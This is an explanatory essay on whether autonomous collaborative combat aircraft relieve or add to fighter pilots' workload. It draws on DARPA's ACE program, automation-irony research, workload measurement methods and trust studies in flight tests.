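# Whether Autonomous Wingmen Relieve Fighter Pilots or Add to Their Workload

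## The claim that autonomy frees pilots to manage the battle

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), or autonomous wingman, is an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed fighters. A pilot in a nearby fighter gives it tasks, and its software works out how to fly them, whereas an operator flies an older remotely piloted drone from a distance. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, calls such aircraft semi-autonomous because they still need human involvement to carry out a mission.

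Supporters argue that autonomous wingmen relieve the pilot because software takes over the flying and detailed tactics, leaving the pilot to manage the battle by choosing goals, targets and priorities. Others worry that directing several aircraft gives pilots more to think about while they are still trying to survive in their own fighter. Research on automation gives this worry some support, since people who supervise machines often find that supervising is itself work.

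The question is now a practical one in the United States, where the Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026 for its first CCAs and the software that will run their missions (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). The two designs are General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The Air Force expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026). Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, are due to be the first to direct them from the air. How many CCAs each pilot will direct is unclear, and past proposals range from three to eight.

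Flight testing is at an early stage. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a single Fury prototype, which carried out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, as D'Urso (2026) described in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. A month later, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs running Shield AI software had flown together and practiced beyond-visual-range combat tactics. These flights show that the aircraft and their software can do such things, but directing one drone through simulated tasks is far less work than the Air Force has in mind for its pilots.

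### What the pilot already does

In combat, the pilot of a single-seat fighter has to fly the jet, scan the sky and the displays, work the sensors, listen to the radio, pick a target, aim a weapon and evade enemy fire, often at the same time. Designers have misjudged, or nearly misjudged, how much of this one person can do. In the 1960s, engineers at McDonnell Aircraft feared that maneuvering the F-4 while running its radar and firing its missiles would overload a lone pilot, so, as Penney recounts, they built a second cockpit for someone to manage the sensors and weapons. The Air Force returned to one seat with the F-15, after advances in cockpit design and computing made it possible to give one pilot more information without more work.

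That history gives some support to both sides. Technology eventually took over most of a crew member's job, but the Air Force first had to put a second person in the aircraft to handle the work that the first wave of technology had created.

Directing CCAs adds work of a different kind. The pilot has to decide which drone should do what, give the order, and check that the drone is carrying it out sensibly. Penney adds that pilots need to compare their own picture of the battle with the one the drones are acting on, and to notice when a drone has met a situation outside its training. They may also have to deal with malfunction warnings from other aircraft, and they need a plan for when the enemy cuts the datalink. Almost all of this work is planning, checking and communicating rather than flying, and it competes for the same thinking capacity that the pilot uses to follow the fight.

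### DARPA's division of labor

The clearest statement of the case for relief comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched in 2019. DARPA argues on its *ACE* program page that a single pilot in contested airspace can be more lethal by directing several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, which requires the pilot to shift from operating one platform to commanding a mission. DARPA therefore splits air combat into two tiers. In the upper tier, the pilot may still set the overall strategy for an engagement, choose and rank targets, and select the weapon. In the lower tier, the autonomy handles the details of how each aircraft maneuvers and the tactics of each engagement.

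The lower tier includes the pilot's own aircraft. DARPA wants the pilot to attend to the wider battle while "their aircraft and teamed unmanned systems are engaged in individual tactics". But an air force can field CCAs without automating the crewed fighter. An F-22 pilot with three CCAs and no such autopilot would have to direct them while still doing all the flying.

According to DARPA, trust makes the handover possible, presumably because a pilot who doubts the software will keep checking it, which takes attention away from the battle. DARPA planned to build that trust first in dogfights, which take place within sight of the enemy, then in longer-range engagements, and then with larger forces of mixed aircraft. It later moved the dogfighting software from the simulator to a modified F-16. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, published around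 the time of the launch, compared the problem to trusting a phone's driving directions, but judged it much harder when the software is experimental and the user may die.

DARPA undertook to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust in autonomy, but calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it. Calibrating trust means matching a pilot's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is. Where the software performs badly, a well-calibrated pilot trusts it less and goes back to watching it. Autonomy can therefore relieve pilots only to the extent that it is reliable and they know how reliable it is.

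DARPA assumes, without arguing for it, that the attention a pilot saves on maneuver will stay free. Dividing the tasks into tiers establishes who does what, but not how much work the upper tier involves. That work very likely grows at least somewhat when there are more aircraft to assign, more targets within reach and more reports coming back.

### The flight lead and the flood of data

Advocates reply that fighter pilots already do this. A flight lead in a formation of four commands three wingmen while also flying a fighter, and Penney, a former F-16 pilot, uses this as her model for controlling CCAs. Jason Clark, a retired Air Force officer who led autonomy work at Raytheon, told the defense news site TWZ in 2022 that his team wanted pilots to give tasks to drones as a flight lead gives them to wingmen, with no more effort than talking to those wingmen takes now. Current practice offers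 some support for this idea. Flight leads already send orders by datalink, and Clark's colleague Steve Fino pointed out that pilots talk to each other in a small, scripted vocabulary that voice-recognition software should handle fairly easily.

The comparison works well for the orders a pilot gives but less well for what the wingman sends back, and Penney's description of formation flying explains why. An experienced wingman volunteers information, suggests a better plan, or answers "unable" and gives the reason. With an inexperienced one, the lead has to watch closely, imagine the view from the other cockpit and "essentially fly the mission for them". Penney calls this directive control. Under descriptive control, the lead states an objective and leaves the method to the wingman, which saves a great deal of work but requires the lead to trust the wingman. A CCA might need little supervision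 on a routine mission, but Penney points out that the software may need directive control in confusing situations, which is also when an overloaded pilot most needs to use descriptive control.

Taken literally, Clark's target would not reduce a flight lead's workload, because directing the drone would take the same effort as directing a human wingman. He seems to have been well aware that drones could add to the workload, since he said that the last thing pilots want is another layer of information to manage in the cockpit.

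Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on December 1, 2026 that operators' mental load already overwhelms their ability to do everything the service needs of them. Trevithick reports him saying that the Air Force risks "drowning people in the data" if it is not careful with its plan to connect CCAs, sensors and pilots. Cropsey wants an interface like a phone's, which is simple to use however complex the machinery behind it, and was not arguing against CCAs. Lockheed Martin (2025) similarly describes its own cockpit controls for drones as "simple and intuitive". Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the controls in one October 2025 test were a tablet. Penney advises against relying on tablets because they draw the pilot's attention away from the other displays.

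DARPA and Cropsey disagree less than they appear to, because they are discussing different tasks. Cropsey worries about deciding where to point, what to shoot and where to go next, which are upper-tier decisions that DARPA leaves to the human. Even software that flew every maneuver perfectly would not solve that problem. The U.S. Air Force also stressed that it was keeping human oversight of weapon release when a Fury prototype fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026.

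### What workload is and how researchers measure it

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that current tasks demand. It differs from task load, which is the amount of work there is to do. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two because experience, stress and fatigue also affect mental workload, so the same task load can overwhelm one operator but not another. Spare capacity is the attention left over once a person is doing the current tasks adequately. When it runs out, the person has reached what researchers call the red line, and taking on another task means dropping something or doing it badly. Too little work also causes problems, because attention drifts and reactions slow.

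People have more than one kind of mental capacity. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, draws on psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource, as two conversations do. Cockpit designers have used this principle. In a story that Penney tells, the first plan for the Sidewinder missile was to show on a gauge whether the missile had locked on to its target. A test pilot objected that he would have to look away from the target to read it, so the engineers switched to an audible tone, which gave him the same information without occupying his eyes.

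Situation awareness is separate from workload. It means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot can have a low workload and still have poor awareness, for instance after handing a task to a machine and no longer following it. Andrews cites experiments by Mica Endsley and David Kaber in which a moderate increase in automation improved the whole system's performance, but workload stayed about the same and the operators' awareness got worse.

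The pilot DARPA describes has shifted attention from maneuvering to managing the battle, and might be working just as hard as before. A workload score, whether high or low, therefore can't settle whether autonomy has freed the pilot to manage the battle. The better test is how much capacity the pilot has for that task and how well he or she does it.

The most familiar of the four main ways to measure workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just finished. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale that runs to 100 in steps of five. A weighted average gives the overall score. The method is cheap and does not disturb the task, but it depends on memory, and Andrews notes that people may accurately recall only the hardest or latest part of what they did. A single score for a ten-minute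 fight also cannot show that the pilot was overwhelmed for fifteen seconds of it.

A second method comes closest to measuring spare capacity directly. The experimenter adds a small extra job, such as pressing a button in time with a tone, and measures how much performance on it falls as the main task gets harder. But the extra job interferes with the main one and may have nothing to do with real operations. Pilots can also decide to ignore it, and then the result reflects their priorities more than their capacity.

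Physiological signals can be recorded without interrupting the pilot. As workload rises, theta activity in the brain tends to strengthen toward the front and center of the head, while alpha activity tends to weaken at the back. Eye trackers add pupil size, blinking and the randomness of the gaze. These signals are continuous and do not rely on anybody's opinion, but they are noisy. Blinks, movement and heartbeats contaminate the brain recording, and changes in light affect the pupils. Movement and changing light are both common in a fighter cockpit.

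Task-based models estimate workload without human participants. An analyst breaks a mission into tasks, estimates how long each takes, and rates its demands on seven channels, including vision, hearing, thought and speech. Software then combines the ratings of overlapping tasks into a workload profile for the whole mission. This makes it easy to compare designs that nobody has built. Strictly, though, such a model calculates task load for a standard pilot, and anything the analyst leaves out adds nothing to the total. Andrews, who used a program of this type called IMPRINT, assumed that pilots had equal ability and that nothing abnormal happened during engagements.

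These measures can disagree. A pilot who responds to a harder fight by trying harder may keep up the extra task while the effort rating climbs. Another may give up on part of the job and report feeling fine. A questionnaire can miss a short peak in workload that is obvious in a model or a brain recording. Planke and colleagues compared several measures on five aerospace students, who each supervised multiple drones in a simulated wildfire search that grew harder over half an hour. Every measure distinguished the phases of the mission, but the best combination of brain and eye signals had an average correlation of only 0.73 with an index of the participants' task activity, leaving close to half of the variation unshared. With so few people and no enemy in the scenario, the study is more informative about the measures than about the fighter pilot's job, but it is a reason to distrust any claim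 about workload that rests on a single measure.

### Relief compared with what

Even with a perfect measure, workload can only be judged higher or lower against a baseline, and the debate over CCAs shifts between three: a pilot fighting alone, a flight lead with human wingmen, and a pilot who steers the drones by hand.

Andrews gives figures for the first and something close to the third. The thesis uses data from a simulator study in which former military pilots directed three drones against four enemy aircraft. Andrews modeled the pilots' tasks, ran a thousand simulated engagements for each arrangement, and averaged the workload over thirty of them. Scores above 60 count as saturation.

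| Arrangement in the model | Average workload | Enemy aircraft surviving, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 33.83 | 3.78 |
| Three drones, told which way to turn and how fast to fly | 43.22 | 2.47 |
| Three drones, told to form up and intercept a target | 42.73 | 1.78 |
| Three drones, told to attack a target and left to work out how | 42.15 | 1.42 |
| Three drones under a mix of these orders, pilot stays out of the fight | 19.77 | 1.95 |

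Directing drones gave the pilot more work than fighting alone. In Andrews's main version of the model, where the pilot mixed the three kinds of order and also fought, average workload was 42.34, a quarter above the lone pilot's. The peaks matter more than the average. Workload reached 61 when a radio call arrived during an attack, while the lone pilot's never passed 47. Andrews judged the extra load manageable and worth the gain, which was large, since the lone pilot usually shot down nobody. That is a reasonable case for CCAs, but "relief" is the wrong word for it because the pilot is busier while achieving more.

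Delegating to the drones instead of steering them cut the modeled pilot's average workload by only about 2.5 percent, even though an order to attack took 5 seconds and the equivalent series of turns and speeds took 40. The saving was small partly because Andrews's model assumes that watching the drones takes the same mental effort whichever kind of order the pilot has given. The true saving is larger if capable drones need less watching, but it is smaller, and could disappear, if pilots find independent tactics harder to follow. Autonomy ought to win this comparison anyway, because few people would propose that a pilot steer three jets by hand while fighting in a fourth.

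A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its software had reduced the pilot's workload, even if pilots in a squadron using it were busier than before.

The thesis gives no figures for a flight lead. Andrews labeled one condition "Traditional Manned Wingman", but it contains no wingmen and is the lone pilot in the first row of the table. Unfortunately, the flight lead is the baseline for Penney and Clark's argument, and probably the one that matters most to an air force choosing between four crewed fighters and one fighter with three CCAs. Three human wingmen do a lot of looking, thinking and deciding without involving their leader. If CCAs replace them, the leader must do whatever part of that work the software does not.

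The last row of the table is the only one in which a pilot with drones has less to do than a pilot alone, and the drop is far larger than any that better drones produced. It came from removing the pilot's own part in the fighting. Some of it may be an artifact, because the tasks Andrews deleted to create this condition included some flying as well as the shooting. Still, the result suggests that the most valuable part of DARPA's offer may be automation of the pilot's own aircraft. However, the pilot in the model held back while the drones went forward, whereas DARPA's pilot would manage the battle from inside a jet that software was flying through a dogfight.

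## Why automation can create new work for the person supervising it

Andrews had to assume how much effort a pilot spends watching a drone carry out an order. But researchers were studying such monitoring long before anyone proposed CCAs, mostly in power stations, chemical plants and airliners. They call the job supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it, and intervenes when needed instead of operating it by hand.

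Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why supervising automation is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but included some examples from cockpits. She argues that a designer who regards people as slow and unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody planned these leftovers as a job. They usually include checking that the automation is working and stepping in when it isn't.

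Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both checking a system and stepping in when it fails. They check badly because the system seldom fails, and they step in badly because they have had little practice and have not been following the details. Paradoxically, only someone who still controls the process by hand could supervise it properly. If anything, the argument gets stronger as automation improves, because a machine that fails once a year gives its supervisor far less practice than one that fails every day.

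The premise that people get the tasks left over from automation only partly fits CCAs, since DARPA deliberately gave the pilot strategy and targeting. It better describes exception handling, the job of noticing, diagnosing and correcting the cases that automation gets wrong or cannot deal with. DARPA's two tiers leave that job out.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring rests on vigilance experiments that N. H. Mackworth reported in 1950. Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot watch for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they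 are.

This irony probably applies less to an air battle than the others do, because a fight may last only minutes and the pilot has too much to attend to. Vigilance matters more on the way there, or on a patrol of several hours in which the CCAs hold formation and nothing goes wrong. The pilot might stop checking the drones long before the fight begins.

Complacency, as well as boredom, can lead people to stop checking a machine. Bainbridge also observes that operators do not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. For a pilot, that could mean fifty uneventful sorties, so complacency could affect even a short, intense mission.

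Engineers often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster, and weigh more factors, than a person can. Even a supervisor who keeps watching then "has been given an impossible task", in Bainbridge's words, because nobody can check in real time that the computer is deciding correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decision.

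When a pilot is supervising drones in combat, a drone that turns in a surprising direction may have found an opening the pilot missed, or it may be making a mistake, and the pilot has perhaps a few seconds to decide which. Bainbridge points out that if people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can keep up with, even where this is less efficient. In a dogfight, that loss of efficiency would be a serious disadvantage.

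The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents do the tasks while a human operator monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong. Checking the computer's actions has arguably become harder since 1983. Bainbridge was thinking of computers that follow explicit rules, so an operator with enough time could compare an action with the rule behind it. Software that has learned its tactics through training may have no written rules to compare with.

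### Taking over with an old picture and rusty skills

According to Bainbridge, operators who run a plant by hand keep conclusions in mind, such as what the process is about to do and what they intend to do about it, rather than raw readings. These conclusions take time to build up, and operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has left the automation to run has no such picture, and must either act on very little information or lose time working out what is going on. Researchers describe this person as out of the loop and say that he or she has lost situation awareness.

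A plant operator can arrive half an hour before a shift to study the process, but a fighter pilot has no such time before an emergency, so taking over from automation is harder in the air than in a plant. Bainbridge thought manual intervention was reasonable when the process could be left for several minutes while the operator diagnosed the problem. When a failure unfolds within seconds, she argued, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Many failures in air combat would presumably unfold that quickly.

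If the autopilot in the pilot's own jet disengages during a hard turn, the pilot has to fly the jet immediately. A CCA may have no direct flight controls for the pilot to use, so taking over means giving it a new order. To choose a sensible order, the pilot has to know where the drone is, what task it was carrying out and what it will do next. Even up-to-date information about this is secondhand, because the pilot never had the view from the drone.

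Some experimental evidence suggests that keeping a person involved in part of a task helps. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an arrangement similar to the one planned for CCAs, in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept final control over weapon release. People responded faster on a monitoring task under this partial automation than under full automation. They tracked least accurately when they did everything by hand, so returning to manual control was not a solution. The experimenters concluded that pilots should keep the decision to release weapons because people performed better that way, whereas the usual argument for human control over weapons is moral or legal.

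Taking over also requires skill, and physical skills fade without use, especially fine judgments about how much to move a control and when. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, waits to see what happened, and then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy input. Each correction adds to the workload. Yet taking over from a failing machine requires unusual actions under pressure, and Bainbridge argues that the person doing it needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

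Airline pilots widely believe that their skills are fading in this way. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reported that 80 percent of 151 respondents to a European Aviation Safety Agency survey agreed that basic flying skills decline for lack of practice. On a question close to Bainbridge's takeover problem, 72 percent agreed that it is difficult to regain control when the automation reaches its limits before disconnecting. As Bainbridge had explained, this might happen because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The survey recorded pilots' opinions and did not test their flying.

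Skills fade over months, so pilots can lose them even though air battles are short. Manual flying skills are most at risk if software takes over the pilot's own jet, as DARPA intends. An F-22 pilot who steers by hand while directing drones will still get plenty of practice at flying.

Tactical judgment may be more vulnerable. Bainbridge believed that people develop the knowledge needed to invent a new strategy only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. She worried that the first supervisors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. The first pilots to direct CCAs will have learned their tactics in crewed fighters, and may find it fairly easy to recognize a drone's tactical mistakes. Later pilots who have delegated those tactics from the start could find it harder, and tests on today's experienced pilots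 would not reveal the problem.

### Less to do in quiet periods and more in busy ones

Automation can also shift work to a busier time. A flight computer that follows a planned route leaves an airline crew with little to do in cruise. But if air traffic control changes the route during the descent, the crew has to reprogram the computer and check what it will do while already talking on the radio and looking out for other aircraft.

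*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines, when the 757 was considered highly automated. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's later summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, explains that such cockpits require less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring, and that total workload could rise or fall. Crews also spent less time looking outside the cockpit when flying near airports, where they are busiest.

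Nine years after Wiener's study, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put fifteen of his statements to pilots of the 757 and the similar 767 at another airline. They received 562 usable replies, from about a fifth of the pilots they had written to. On a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, the statement that automation frees the pilot to manage the flight averaged 3.79. The statement that automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to monitor, averaged 2.69, which is mild disagreement. Wiener's pilots had split almost evenly on that statement, and these pilots were also divided, though less sharply. They were divided too on whether setting up the automation takes longer than flying the same situation by hand, where the average was 3.17.

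These answers are mostly good news for DARPA, since one of the most popular statements in the survey, about being free to manage, is very close to what DARPA promises. Some of the extra monitoring may be part of learning to use automation, because pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to say that it had failed to reduce their workload. However, an airline crew has two people and a planned route, and is not under fire, so the replies can't show whether automation would save a lone pilot in combat more work than it adds.

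*Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995) surveyed 132 pilots of three advanced airliners. The pilots thought automation had reduced their physical workload more than their mental workload, compared with older cockpits. They also rated 31 cockpit systems by how much attention each took. Systems that needed a lot of data entry or constant monitoring tended to feel obtrusive, and pilots attended to the automation instead of the job it was there to do. Pilots gave high priority to getting more help with planning, communication, and managing systems and tasks, especially when they were busy. These tasks are much like the upper-tier work that DARPA leaves to the human.

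Automation can help in busy periods too, and some of the best evidence is in Bainbridge's own paper. In experiments by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth when something went wrong with their aircraft, apparently because they no longer had to fly it from moment to moment. DARPA is counting on this effect. The same pilots planned in less depth when the trouble came from the environment, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it.

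Bainbridge also cites two contrary results. In one study, people let a computer assign tasks when the load was light but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. In the other, the system performed worse with a computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's answers too.

A plausible reading of all four results is that automation relieves a busy person when it takes over a whole task, and adds work when the person keeps doing the task and also checks the machine's work. For example, a pilot who orders a drone to intercept a target gains time by turning to something else, but takes on extra work by also working out the intercept to check that the drone is doing it properly.

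### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If Bainbridge is right, adding automation should improve results when it works and worsen them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder. DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes over more of the steps from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or when it does any of those steps with less human input.

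Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that an outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell.

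| Outcome as automation increased | Studies | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload figure supports a common reply to Bainbridge, which is that much automation does make routine work easier. But it is an average, and the results varied a lot between studies. Reported workload fell with more automation in six studies, showed no relation to it in four, and rose strongly in two. Some experiments therefore support the promise that a new system will reduce workload, but they don't show that automation always does so.

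The trade-off was much steeper in the six studies where automation moved from interpreting a situation to choosing what to do about it. In those studies, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although not all six tested a breakdown. A drone that works out for itself how to carry out an order to attack goes well beyond interpreting the situation.

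Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, do not think these findings apply to professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. Across the four, they found little sign of a trade-off. But there is little evidence either way, because only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured both reported workload and recovery from a breakdown. In that study, neither was related to the degree of automation.

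In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the tree-felling comparison predicts. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure.

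Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a computer system that helped crews work through test procedures, kept working. It would be unsurprising if the system helped crews deal with the valve. In the test of situation awareness, operators judged how important various readings were, which an expert might be able to do without having followed events. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remained open for complex work.

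They are right that the experiment did not test what happens when the automation fails. But that doesn't show their own view holds for experts, because the study of air traffic controllers in their meta-analysis did include a breakdown and found no such trade-off. For CCAs, the equivalent of the broken valve is an enemy doing something unexpected while the drones' software works well. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to hope that skilled pilots will cope with that, although a plant crew has several people and usually more time. It gives no such reason for hope when the drones malfunction.

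### Better scores without less workload

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes an Army experiment with 17 of the service's aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Their task was much simpler than running a nuclear plant. In each of four five-minute trials, they had to track a target with a joystick, manage resources, answer communications and monitor a system, all at once. They could hand any of these jobs to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in half the trials and 90 percent reliable in the others.

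Aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, by about 1.06 points for each 10 percent increase in use. The workload they reported during the trials hardly changed (p = 0.957, meaning no detectable relationship with automation use). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was performing reliably, so handing over a task did not make the job feel easier.

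This would fit Bainbridge's argument well, but there is another explanation. The aviators chose when to use the automation, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. If people turn to automation because they are busy, and it then relieves them, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible relationship. The experiment had no trials without automation, which would have helped to settle this. It is decent evidence that performance can improve without people feeling less busy, but weak evidence that the automation gave them no relief.

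Research on cars has produced a similar puzzle. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies putting workload under partial automation at about the level of manual driving. One likely reason is that the driver still has to watch the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, distinguishes cruise control that adjusts the car's speed, which leaves the driver attending to the road, from highly automated driving, which allows the driver to turn to something else. Drivers who did so had worse situation awareness than people driving by hand. DARPA hopes for the second arrangement, in which the pilot can stop watching the flying, but the pilot would then probably know less about it when something goes wrong.

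Pilots may also rely on automation without adjusting for how reliable it is. The Army aviators used it about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable, and the trust they reported on questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. Both levels may have seemed good enough for a five-minute exercise with nothing at stake. Still, the result is a problem for DARPA's plan to measure and calibrate trust, because a pilot's stated trust may not reliably predict what the pilot will do.

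Without being prompted, the aviators handed resource management to the automation in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in only 24. Autonomy relieves a pilot of work like steering a target tracker, but much of the work that directing collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) adds is communicating and monitoring.

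## Monitoring an autopilot that flies the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight

The Army aviators mostly kept the monitoring job for themselves, even in an exercise with nothing at stake. A pilot who hands a fighter to software during a dogfight has a much better reason to keep watching, because the pilot is sitting in it. Yet DARPA's ACE program proposes this handover. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* quotes Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who worked on the program's trust research, as saying that the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". Highland said the pilot becomes a "fighter manager" who is "ideally" free to do other tasks.

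The software flies well enough that pilots might be tempted to let it handle a dogfight. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, with guns as the only weapon. Software from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program began flying the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022. Defense One (2024) reported 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but according to Edwards Air Force Base they never had to during the dogfights.

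That is a real achievement, but 21 flights are too few to establish how often a pilot would need to step in. Even if none of them had needed an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 percent of flights, at the 95 percent confidence level. The safety pilots were also there to watch the software, whereas the claim about relief depends on how well a pilot copes with watching it while running a battle.

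### A human stand-in for the autopilot

To find out, ACE researchers took test pilots up in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers owned by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions, so it seemed to the pilot in the other seat that the AI was flying. The second pilot had a battle-management task and could disengage the autopilot at any time. The laboratory recorded that pilot's reactions.

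This arrangement has a big advantage over a simulator because the turns press the pilot into the seat and the other aircraft is real. But the pilot under test presumably knew that a trained human was sitting in front, and so may have watched the autopilot less closely than someone alone with it would. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes plans for trust flights in the X-62A, where the software moves the controls itself, following a simulator event in January 2023.

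Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE in its early years, explained the logic of the experiments in a slide presentation, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022). He proposed dividing the pilot's attention between a mission commander's task and a partly automated dogfight, while an eye tracker on the helmet recorded where that attention went. The commander's task serves as an extra job for measuring the pilot's spare capacity, and it is also the job DARPA wants the pilot to do.

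### What glances and disengagements reveal

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), the main published result from this line of work, reports a live-flight experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios. In each scenario, the pilot did a mission-manager task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission-manager task to find out whether they could measure trust during the flight instead of asking about it afterward.

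They identified three possible signs of trust, which were whether the pilot disengaged the autopilot, the pilot's mental workload, measured continuously, and the cross-check ratio. The ratio is named after the pilot's habit of scanning between sources of information. Javorsek had described the comparison behind it to reporters in 2021. According to The Next Web's *DARPA to test AI-controlled jets in live-fly dogfights after successful simulations* (2021), the researchers used head and eye tracking to compare how much a pilot looked out of the window to check on the autonomy with how much time the pilot spent on battle management. A pilot who keeps looking up presumably trusts the autopilot less than one who works on the display.

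Each of these signals can have explanations other than the pilot's trust in the autopilot. A disengagement might reflect distrust, or it might be the correct response to an autopilot that was about to make a serious mistake. A pilot may look outside to find the enemy rather than to check the autopilot, or may stop looking because the battle-management task has become too hard to leave. Workload also rises as that task gets harder. If the workload measure relies on heart activity, as it did in a related project with the same type of jet, the physical strain of a hard turn will affect it too. Using several signals together helps, since a pilot who constantly looks up, falls behind on the other task and finally takes the controls is unlikely to trust the autopilot.

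Highland and colleagues validated their signals against conventional self-reports of trust, which is a reasonable start. But in the Army experiment, aviators' self-reported trust did not predict how much they used the automation. If the same is true in a dogfight, a signal's agreement with a questionnaire is weak evidence that it will predict whether a pilot leaves the autopilot on.

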